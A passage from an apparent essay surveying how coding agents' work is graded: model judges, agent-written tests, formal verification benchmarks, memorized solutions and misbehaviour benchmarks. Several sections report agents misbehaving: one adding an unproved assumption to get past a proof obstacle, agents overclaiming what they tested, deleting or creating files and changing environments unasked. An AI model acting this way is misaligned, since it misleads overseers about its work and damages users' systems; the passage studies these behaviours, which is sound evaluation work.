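The new version is 5 points better, but the judge's verdicts show a lead of 9 points, and the correction increases that to 22.5. The correction divides the 9-point lead by the share of correct patches the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect patches it accepts. That difference is 0.4 here, so the correction makes any error caused by a change in those shares 2.5 times as large.

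The real judges behaved much like this. Correcting their verdicts with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the measured difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate. Taking a majority vote of the three judges didn't help either, because they tended to err in the same direction.

### Agreeing on the standard first

A judge can also apply a different standard from the one the benchmark intended. Li found a clear case outside coding, in a benchmark of customer-service agents. Under the shop's policy, agents could not use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule constantly, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The official grader checked only whether the shop's database ended up correct, and it scored GPT-4o 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, enforced the rule and scored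 GPT-4o almost 18 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either standard is defensible, but someone has to choose one before grading starts.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, uses written criteria to assess an agent's work. Senior engineers wrote its 60 tasks and 1,287 criteria, and the agent never sees the criteria. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster". A criterion might require the agent to avoid breaking a neighbouring feature, to question a false assumption in the request, or to say truthfully what it tested.

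The grader is GPT-6 Sol, working as an agent. It reads the code and the record of the attempt, and can run the program. For 44 of the tasks, it also gets the results of automatic checks, usually the project's own tests, but it can overrule them. It marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail, and must cite its evidence. The task's author gives each criterion a severity, which the grader doesn't see. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion of the two highest severities.

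Of these 374 decisive criteria, 203 (54%) concern something other than whether the code works. On the November leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33.9%. Scores are low partly by design, because every task began with something a leading model had got wrong.

Heiner and colleagues compared three language models, as possible graders, with software engineers. Each model agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of the criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. Heiner and colleagues say they chose GPT-6 Sol, which was not one of the three, after it did about as well as more expensive models in an internal comparison.

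An attempt has to meet about six decisive criteria per task, so small grading error rates matter. If the grader had an independent 15% chance of getting each criterion wrong, a perfect attempt would pass only 38% of the time (0.85⁶). Claude Fable 5.2 scores well above that, so the grader is probably wrong less than 15% of the time on decisive criteria, or its errors cluster in a few tasks.

A model grader may agree with engineers as often as they agree with each other and still be biased. Two engineers may disagree more or less at random, in which case their mistakes would mostly cancel over many attempts. A model's mistakes may all favour the same kind of agent, as they did in Li's study. The sudo L7 ranking at least gives no sign that the grader favours its own developer's models, since the grader comes from OpenAI and Anthropic's models took the top three places.

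### Writing the tests

If a model writes tests instead of giving a verdict, anyone can rerun them and see why a patch failed. But the tests may be wrong, and *SWEPatchTest*, the benchmark with the Caddy example, measures how often.

Lu and colleagues took 619 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. For each task, they collected patches from many models and ran the official tests on them. After removing near-duplicates, they had 82,579 patches, of which 27,749 passed and 54,830 failed. An agent writes its own tests for each issue, and the benchmark runs them on every patch for that task.

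Let Rᵢ be the set of right patches for task i and Wᵢ the set of wrong ones. The benchmark computes three numbers for each task:

cᵢ = (patches in Rᵢ that the agent's tests accept) / |Rᵢ|

wᵢ = (patches in Wᵢ that the agent's tests reject) / |Wᵢ|

gᵢ = 1 if the agent's tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference patch, and 0 otherwise.

A test run that crashes or times out counts as neither accepting nor rejecting the patch. Averaging each number over the N = 619 tasks gives the share of right patches accepted, the share of wrong patches rejected and the share of reference patches recognised. The main score, the joint validation rate, is much stricter:

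JVR = (1/N) × (number of tasks where gᵢ = 1, wᵢ = 1 and cᵢ = 1).

If an agent's tests for a task accept every correct patch and reject nine of ten wrong ones, then cᵢ = 1 and wᵢ = 0.9, and the agent gets no credit for that task in the joint rate.

| Agent's model | Reference recognised | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Every right patch accepted | Every wrong patch rejected | Joint validation rate |
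|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 50.20% | 88.57% | 28.59% | 47.66% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 62.19% | 83.74% | 30.37% | 34.89% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 66.76% | 85.91% | 31.34% | 32.47% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 40.64% | 80.24% | 22.94% | 49.43% | 5.98% |

GPT-5.6-sol scored highest, though the top three models are too close to rank with confidence. Its tests accepted the reference patch on 59.29% of the tasks, but they gave the right verdict on every patch for only 9.21%. Some earlier benchmarks of test writing, such as SWT-Bench, check only the reference patch. Others also include wrong patches, but none that Lu and colleagues list includes a pool of other correct patches, so they would miss many cases where tests reject a correct patch.

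The joint rate makes the tests look worse than they would be in many uses. The average task has 133 patches, so a set of tests with an independent 99% chance of being right about each patch would be right about all of them only 26% of the time. In practice, one bad test affects many similar patches, so the real figure would be higher than that, but adding patches to the benchmark would still lower every score. Lu and colleagues also left out issues that most agents could easily write a test for.

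The bigger reservation is that the benchmark counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. If an agent's test catches a real mistake that the official tests miss, the benchmark therefore records a false rejection. Lu and colleagues screened the official tests, which should have removed the worst cases, but disputes like the one over Caddy's address order remain.

So few correct patches are accepted that such disputes can't easily explain the shortfall, which also appears in experiments that use other labels. Zhang and colleagues built *Veritas* mainly to generate graders for tasks that have none. A coding agent gets the task and the starting files and, without seeing a solution or any attempts, writes a program that will later pass or fail other agents' work.

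They measured agreement with the official graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If p is the share of verdicts that match and q the share expected to match by chance, then

κ = (p − q)/(1 − q).

If a third of the attempts are right and the grader passes a third, the agreement expected by chance, q, is 5/9. A kappa of 0.72 then means that about 88% of the verdicts match. Zhang and colleagues counted a missing verdict as a wrong one.

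Veritas tells the agent exactly what evidence the grader will have and gives it general rules, such as checking the type of an error rather than its exact message. When all scaffolds used GLM-5.2, graders from Veritas scored 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, and those from seven ordinary scaffolds scored between 0.40 and 0.69. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas scored 0.47 and the ordinary scaffolds scored between −0.04 and 0.39, partly because they often produced no working grader. With GPT-5.6-sol, though, OpenAI's own scaffold did better than Veritas on both benchmarks.

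Most of the attempts in this experiment were easy to classify. On SWE-bench Verified they included the reference patch, an empty patch and the reference patch with one line missing. Even so, the Veritas graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. According to Zhang and colleagues, the official graders more often make the opposite error of accepting wrong work.

Models therefore seem to be too lenient when they read a patch and too strict when they write tests. This makes sense if the request leaves a detail open, such as how to round 0.125 to two decimal places. A model reading a patch that returns 0.12 has no particular reason to object. A model writing a test has to choose an expected value, and if it chooses 0.13, the test will fail reasonable patches that return 0.12.

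### Tests that fit the solution

Many correct patches fail because a test expects a particular function name or layout, as in the Pylint task. A model could avoid this by reading the submitted patch and then writing tests that call the functions it contains.

In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, experts write a recipe for checking each feature, and a "validation agent" uses it to write tests for the particular solution an agent has submitted. This allows the requests to be short. One request shown on the website has 639 characters and names nothing in the code, while a SWE-bench Pro task shown for comparison has 6,008 characters and names about 39 functions, files and other code items.

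Snorkel AI counts a patch as a "tasteful solve" only if it passes both these tests and the fixed tests, scores more than half on a written rubric, keeps a measure of bloat below 2, and gets more than 2 out of 5 for following the project's practices and for taste. Claude Opus 4.8 led an early version of the leaderboard, from mid-2026, with 24.0%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 16.0%. The score doesn't show how many of the other patches were incorrect and how many were correct but poorly written.

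A model that has read the solution may write tests that the solution passes even if the solution is wrong. If the patch rounds half up, for example, the model may write a test that expects 0.125 to become 0.13 when the shop wanted a different rounding rule. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this tendency is, though not on Senior SWE-Bench.

The benchmark by Zhong and colleagues has 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. The agent gets one written requirement and some code that is supposed to meet it, and must write checks and inputs to run them on. It is told to follow the requirement rather than the code. The researchers then run the checks on a correct implementation, on one that breaks the requirement, and on others that differ from the correct one only in ways the requirement allows. The checks are faithful if they reject the broken version and accept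 all the others.

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. The checks caught the broken version on 65% to 82% of tasks, but rejected code that the requirement allowed on 15% to 27%. The broken versions were hard to catch because Zhong and colleagues kept only those that passed the project's own tests. Models created and screened these versions, but two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and agreed with the labels on 98%.

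The agents in that experiment had seen the correct code. Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 tasks, but replaced the correct code with the broken code without telling the agents.

| Model | Faithful checks: correct code shown | Faithful checks: broken code shown | Broken version caught: correct code shown | Broken version caught: broken code shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65% | 46% | 83% | 78% |
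| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 21% | 66% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 28% | 70% | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68% | 39% | 75% | 44% |

Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually judged their checks to be wrong when those checks failed on the broken code, so they caught far fewer broken versions. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually attributed these failures to the code, correctly. But their checks also contained unstated requirements, and they rejected the correct implementation much more often than before.

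A validation agent faces a similar situation, because it also has to check code that may be wrong. A good recipe should help, because an expert has already decided what the feature must do and the model only has to find out how to call it. How much it helps depends on how much the recipe leaves to the model.

### Shared blind spots

The best argument for replacing tests with model judges is that tests fail in ways a model can avoid. A model can accept an unexpected function name, notice a password on the screen, and grade a task that has no tests. Earlier audits found unfair or weak tests in a large part of the main benchmarks, so a judge doesn't have to meet a very high standard to improve on the tests.

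The main objection to having a language model judge an agent's work is that the check is partly circular. An agent usually checks its work before submitting it and fixes the mistakes it finds, so the mistakes that remain are the ones it missed. A judge trained on similar data is likely to miss them too. For example, if neither the agent nor the judge considers ties, the agent can write a patch that handles them wrongly and the judge will accept it. Using a different company's model may not help much if both models learned from the same public code.

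Lu and colleagues found that training a model on good examples of test writing also made it better at fixing bugs, raising its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.5% to 71.8%. This suggests that the two tasks draw on some of the same abilities. Li found that judges accepted failed patches more often on issues that few other agents had solved. The estimated acceptance rate for failed patches was 38 to 48 percentage points higher on issues that no other agent had solved than on issues that all of them had, or 20 to 24 points higher after adjusting for the agent and the project.

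Shared blind spots would produce that result, but so would unfair tests. If every patch fails a task because its test requires a name that nobody could guess, a judge that accepts those patches is right. The audits can't fully settle which explanation matters more, because several, including Datacurve's, used models to decide which patches were correct.

Defenders of model judges reply that a judge doesn't have to rely on its own opinion. If it can run the program, it will find out that a patch like Qwen's crashes on an output with no `flush` method, even if it missed this while reading. Farrag cites an experiment in which six models reviewed coding agents' patches. When they received the official test results, five of the six rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. The official results nearly give away the answer, though, so this is the most that such evidence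 could help. In another study that Farrag cites, telling two judges that all the tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts.

Running a program removes one source of error because the judge can see what the program does, but the judge must still decide what it should do. For example, a judge that runs the rounding function on 0.125 sees that it returns 0.12, but has to determine whether that is right. The agents in SpecGuardBench could run the code as often as their budget allowed, and they still copied the code's behaviour into their checks.

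To make that decision, the judge needs information that came from neither the agent nor another model. The engineers' criteria in sudo L7 are one source, and the shop's accounts would be another. This information makes the judge more trustworthy, but a person has to do much of the work that writing tests would have required.

Evaluators can also use a judge on every task and check its verdicts against tests or human reviewers on a random sample. The sample has to include the new agent's work, since the judge's error rates on an older agent's work don't carry over. Li simulated this with 80 sampled tasks per pair of versions. With the test results alone, the 95% interval for the difference between the two versions was 14.9 points wide on average. Adding a judge's verdicts on all the tasks narrowed it to 14.2.

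## Can an agent's program be proved correct?

Running the rounding function shows what it does on the prices tried, but a proof can cover every possible price. In formal verification, someone uses a logical language to state what a program must do, then proves that the program does it. A computer checks each step of the proof.

The usual notation comes from a 1969 paper by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. A Hoare triple consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition:

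{x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y > 0}

In words, if x is at least 0 before the program runs, and the program sets y to x + 1 and finishes, then y is greater than 0. We can prove this by replacing y in the postcondition, y > 0, with x + 1, the value the program gives it. The result is x + 1 > 0, which follows from x ≥ 0.

This proof treats x as an ordinary whole number. Java's `int` type can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that number gives a negative result. The triple is therefore false for Java unless the precondition also excludes the largest value.

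Loops are harder because they may repeat any number of times. The usual solution is an invariant, a statement that is true before the first repetition and that every repetition keeps true. If a program sorts a list by inserting one item at a time, the invariant might be that the items inserted so far are in order. Finding a suitable invariant is often the hardest part of the proof.

The benchmarks below mostly use Dafny, Verus (which works on Rust programs) and Lean. Dafny and Verus turn the program and its specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver looks for a case that breaks the postcondition. The program passes if the solver reports that there is none. In Lean, the author writes out the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

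### Sorting with an empty list

Suppose an agent has to write a sorting function, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list is useless, but it can easily be proved to meet this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order.

The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and this requirement is easy to state slightly wrong. The table shows four possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3].

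| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same set of values | In order, each value as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| [0, 0, 0] | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [1, 3] | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| [1, 3, 3] | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The last specification allows only one output for any list of numbers. But if the items are customers sorted by surname, it allows two customers called Smith to come out in either order, which matters if someone had already sorted the list by first name. It also sets no time limit, so a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would meet it, although at a billion orders a second the program could take 77 years to sort 20 items.

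Models sometimes write specifications that are too weak. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote weak, overly strong and correct postconditions for the same program in different attempts. Dafny accepted the program every time, and only tests revealed which postconditions were wrong.

### Who writes the specification?

Most benchmarks of verified code supply the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model writes the code and the proof. A script inserts both into a fixed file, rejects known tricks such as assuming something false (from which anything follows), and runs the verifier. If the proof fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

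Between them, nine models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%. The mix of tasks differed between languages, but *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 77 algorithms in all three and found the same order, with success rates of 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

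*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on each part of the job separately, using 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 did best.

| Given | GPT-5.5 had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Code | 97.5% |
| Description | Specification | 57.2% |
| Specification and code | Proof | 13.8% |
| Description | All three | 6.8% |

By October 2026, the proofs were no longer an obstacle on this benchmark. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The comparison with GPT-5.5 isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt in Verus, while Opus could run Lean any number of times and revise its proof. But newer models clearly made a difference too.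 On ten of the theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts, while Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 48 of 50.

These proofs are about translated specifications, so a mistake in translation could make a proof worthless. Serbanuta and colleagues confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations with tests and checked another 211 in other ways. They found no errors, but neither kind of check covered the remaining 138.

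A model can also write the specification itself, which is closer to what an agent must do with an ordinary request. In *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the model reads a description of a Lean function, writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden one. It then writes the function and proves it correct. No system in the original study completed more than one of the 161 problems.

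In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran newer agents on CLEVER, and the best completed 59 problems. They also found that 80 of the 161 hidden specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

Many of the errors were logical mistakes. Suppose a specification should read "if the list is not empty, the output is its largest item", but instead reads "the list is not empty, and the output is its largest item". No program can meet the second version for an empty list. Sosso and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 15 problems. Other errors made the specification too weak, which is harder to notice because the proof still succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications.

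CLEVER's equivalence test also had a loophole. It treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet both, so two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent even if they describe different tasks. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

### Testing the specification

One way to find such mistakes is to test the specification on outputs known to be right or wrong. The specification is too strong if it rejects a right output and too weak if it accepts a wrong one.

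Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*. Their system makes a small change to a correct output, such as switching true to false, adding a small amount to a number or deleting an item from a list. Deleting an item from [1, 3, 3] can give [1, 3], which a sorting specification that requires only order would wrongly accept.

In one example, a function must decide whether an array is a rotated sorted list, such as [3, 1, 2]. A draft specification required only that the array be such a list whenever the function returns true, so a function that always returns false would satisfy it. The system caught the mistake on the input [1, 2, 3], for which the specification accepted false as well as the correct answer, true.

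Feng and colleagues tried the method on CLEVER and on *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 Lean problems that come with code, specifications and tests. They found defects in 18 CLEVER problems and, with help from an AI prover, in 16 from VERINA. But Sosso and colleagues later flagged 80 of CLEVER's specifications, so testing had missed most of the errors. A test can expose a bad specification only if it uses an input that the specification handles incorrectly. The method also assumes that each input has one correct output, so it would wrongly flag a specification that deliberately allows both ways of rounding a tie.

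Xie and colleagues also used whole programs. For each problem in VeriContest, they took a Rust solution that an online judge had accepted and proved that it met the specification. This is good evidence that the specification isn't too strong. To find specifications that were too weak, they ran deliberately broken versions of the solution and checked whether the specification accepted the wrong outputs.

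This exposed 60 incomplete specifications. In one problem, the function must return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for both if the number is missing. The specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8].

### Whole projects

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moved from single functions to 43 Lean projects adapted from real software in Python and other languages. People reviewed all 2,705 specifications. The agent writes the code and has 90 minutes to prove that the code meets every specification in the project. GPT-5.5 met 87% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects.

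In one example, a specification for a bank's ledger requires a new account to start with a balance of zero. A function that created the account and erased all the others would meet this specification, so another specification has to rule that out. Ye and colleagues let agents report a faulty specification by proving that no program could meet it, and they used these proofs to correct the benchmark. Such proofs can't detect a specification that is merely too weak.

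In three projects, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to prove correct. The replacements met every specification but would not have satisfied someone who needed the original's speed.

The largest example so far is an operating-system kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, or about 240 lines for every line of the kernel. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

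The agents were good at writing proofs but bad at choosing the concepts to build them on, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed most of the concepts themselves. In total, their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. One agent failed to notice a bug in the kernel, so it changed the code and added an unproved assumption to get past the problem.

Their main theorem limits what the system can print on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This holds however the processor cores interleave their work, and even after a power failure and restart. But the theorem doesn't require the system to print anything, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfied the sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it does respond. The theorem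 also doesn't rule out one program secretly reading another's data.

### Bugs outside the proof

In early 2026, Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always returns the original. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, presents this in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) as a sign that AI can already convert production software to a verified form.

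This theorem would hold even for a pair of functions that returned every file unchanged. The new version also passed zlib's existing tests, which is better evidence that it works.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using Claude to attack the new library, lean-zip, with 105 million automatically generated inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code, but found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

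One was in the zip archive reader, which nobody had written proofs for. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs in order to run. Every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works. The runtime added 24 to the requested memory size, and for the largest requests the sum wrapped around to a small number, as it does with Java's `int`. The program could then write far more data than the reserved space could hold.

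The verifier can have bugs too. Verus relies on an automatic solver called z3, and Philipp (2026) found in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that z3 could wrongly report that a set of conditions was impossible to satisfy. Because a verifier uses the solver to check whether any input breaks the postcondition, this error can make a faulty program pass. Philipp also found faults in four other solvers and three proof checkers. In Philipp's system, the solver must justify its answer in a form that a separate, verified program can check. The system also includes a list of everything that people still have to trust, including their own review of the specifications.

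### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists and philosophers argued about what proofs of program correctness can establish long before agents wrote any. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people have read the proof, explained it to colleagues, simplified it and used the result. They said nobody would do this with proofs about programs, which are too long and dull. They also argued that what people want from a program is informal, so the step from there to a formal specification must be informal too, and no proof can cover it.

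Defenders of verification reply to the first argument that a computer can check a proof however long and tedious it is, so nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines about xv6. People still have to trust the theorem's statement, the hardware model and the checker. Thousands of other proofs rely on the same checker, so its bugs are more likely to be found. I don't expect any single proof to get that much attention.

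The second argument has held up better. CLEVER's specifications had been public for about a year before Sosso and colleagues reported that half were arguably wrong. A proof checker had already accepted proofs based on some of them.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about a program on an abstract machine, but that only observation can show whether a physical computer behaves like that machine. Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that Fetzer had misrepresented their field. Others pointed out that all applied mathematics has this limitation. An engineer's calculations for a bridge are useful even though they assume that the steel behaves as the model predicts.

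The xv6 project supports both sides. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their hardware model against an emulator, a simulated processor and a real circuit board, and checked that the model allowed every result they observed. Such tests cover only a sample of what the hardware can do, as Fetzer's argument implies. But through the proof work they found a mistake in the official processor model, which they corrected before relying on it.

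## Does it matter how the agent reached a passing result?

A proof that a program is correct is just as valid if the agent copied the program from memory or deleted someone's files while writing it, and the same is true of a passing test. For example, an agent given the Django username task could pass by remembering the published fix. It could still pass if it also upgraded three unrelated packages on the user's computer and then reported that it ran Django's whole test suite when it ran only one file.

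SWE-bench would count the task as solved, and the patch would be correct. But anyone deciding whether to rely on this agent would also want to know whether it worked out the fix, whether it stayed within its instructions and whether its report was true.

### Remembering the answer

In the February 2026 study that found flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also tested for contamination, meaning a model's exposure in training to a benchmark's tasks or solutions. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, tests and reference patch. GPT-5 then had 15 turns with each of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to elicit what that model had memorized. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the reply revealed beyond what was in the prompt. If the contamination looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much.

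Given only the task's ID, Gemini reproduced the Django username fix, including the new pattern and the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines that a fix had removed from the astronomy library Astropy, along with the comment above them. This is weaker evidence that the model had seen the fix, because those lines were in Astropy before it and Opus could have learned them from any older copy.

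For django-11451, GPT-5.2 was given part of a sentence saying that the login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It then reproduced from memory the two lines that the developers had added. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function. Django lets a site identify users by another field, such as an email address, and the function checks that field if it gets no username. GPT-5.2's version returns before that check, so it would reject a login submitted under the email field.

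OpenAI published only examples, so these tests don't show how often memory changed a result. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is a better clue. The hidden tests for one of them, django-14725, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the idea that Django had perhaps added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. If all 31 passes came from memory, they raised its score by 6.2 percentage points. Some may have been good guesses, but memory may also have helped on fair tasks.

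A patch recalled from memory can be correct and still be weak evidence of how the model would do on new work. If a model remembers the solutions to a share m of a benchmark's tasks and can work out a share s of the rest, its score is m + (1 − m)s. With m = 20% and s = 50%, it scores 60%. On a company's own code, where it has nothing to remember, it would solve 50% of similar tasks. A model that remembers nothing and solves 55% of the tasks in both settings would score lower on the benchmark but be more useful to the company.

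Measuring m is hard because there is no sharp line between remembering a fix and knowing the project well. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, while people judged whether its replies contained details it hadn't been shown. Every model recalled something about more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and parts of the patch or tests for more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model named the right file, which someone who knows Django can often guess from the issue.

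Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by renaming files, classes and functions, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered definitions, reworded the issues and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Four models' solve rates fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, mostly because of the new names.

The disguise removes an agent's ordinary knowledge of Django as well as its memory of the fix, and it would slow a human expert too. On one task, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. To check that the disguise hadn't simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the number of tasks the same model solved by about a quarter. A similar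 drop here would be only four or five tasks, which the comparison could easily have missed.

Recall may matter most on difficult tasks. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded tasks with signs of contamination, the resolution rates of the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8%. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, every submission's rate fell by more than a fifth.

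Some newer models also have this problem. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build programs that already exist in public, and measures what share of the 12-token sequences in an agent's code also appear in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had between 24 and 30 tasks with more than 50% overlap, while eight other models had none.

### Tasks the model has not seen

One remedy for memorization is to test on issues that people reported after the model was trained. Chen and colleagues note that such collections are small and cover fewer kinds of issue. They also become outdated, because the next model may have trained on them. A low score on new tasks also doesn't show how much memorization had raised the score on the old ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17% of the new tasks and 47% of SWE-bench Verified, but disguising the Verified projects lowered its score there by only 11 points, so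 the new tasks were probably harder as well.

Another remedy is to write original tasks, as DeepSWE does. OpenAI favours privately written tasks for the same reason, though it says they take a lot of resources. Once the solutions to original tasks are public, later models can learn them too.

It takes less work to keep the old tasks and drop the suspicious ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this for its headline SWE-bench scores when it released Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas* also compared agents' passing patches with its own reference patches and found no sign that agents had copied them verbatim, but this kind of comparison would miss a model that remembered only the name `edit_only` and wrote the rest itself.

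Private code is the most thorough protection, as long as it stays private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built on production code that the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, a billing service has been issuing invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some get it from an outside tax authority, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers must never be charged tax. The agent has to find out from the code and the connected services how each case works.

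Each of eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI came second with 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so solving one more in all eight attempts would add ten points, twice the gap between first and second place.

The results also come from the company that made the benchmark, and keeping code private makes outside audits harder. Outsiders could find the unfair tests in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. The low scores don't prove that agents rely on memory for their higher scores elsewhere, since working on a tax system spread over several services may be harder than fixing a typical Django bug.

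### Passing by luck

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that agents sometimes pass a task without doing it, even when the task is new to them.

An agent can also do the task badly and pass anyway. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such "lucky passes" among 1,136 passing attempts by eight models at 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They scored each attempt on how well it matched a combined map of the steps taken in other passing attempts at the same task, and on whether it moved in a sensible order from exploring the code to editing it and then checking the result. They counted 10.7% of the passes as lucky, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

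Of the 122 "lucky" passes, 42 came from repeated trial and error, 41 were partial fixes that the tests were too weak to catch, 19 were short attempts with no checking, and 5 involved far too much exploring. The other 15 were valid solutions reached by an unusual route, so they arguably don't belong on the list. Only the partial fixes cast much doubt on the patch itself, and better tests would catch them. Trial and error wastes time but is mostly harmless unless a failed attempt can do damage.

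### Staying within instructions

An agent asked to write one function may also rewrite the description above it, leave test scripts behind or install an unwanted package. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) measures how often this happens. Its benchmark has about 7,400 small tasks from 115 real projects. The agent has to write a missing function, move or delete something, or run or test a function.

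The checks cover 11 kinds of misbehaviour in four groups. The code group covers invalid syntax and unrequested changes to the surrounding code, the function's signature or its body. The file group covers creating, changing or deleting files without being asked, and reading the wrong ones. The system group covers unnecessary changes to the environment and excessive use of resources. The last group covers only failing to do the task. Seven of the checks compare files before and after the attempt or parse the code, while a language model judges the other four from the agent's logs.

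The table shows selected results for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Misbehaviour | Writing a function | Moving or deleting | Running or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created unrequested files | 4.7% | 2.0% | 79.0% |
| Read too few or too many files | 23.0% | 18.5% | 73.5% |
| Changed unrelated files | 1.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Deleted files without being asked | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Changed the environment unnecessarily | 9.8% | 11.0% | 28.0% |
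| Failed to do the task | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

When asked to run or test a function, this agent almost always did so, but in more than a quarter of cases it also changed the environment unnecessarily. An ordinary benchmark would record only the success. Some of these violations are trivial, but a leftover test script counts the same as a deleted file.

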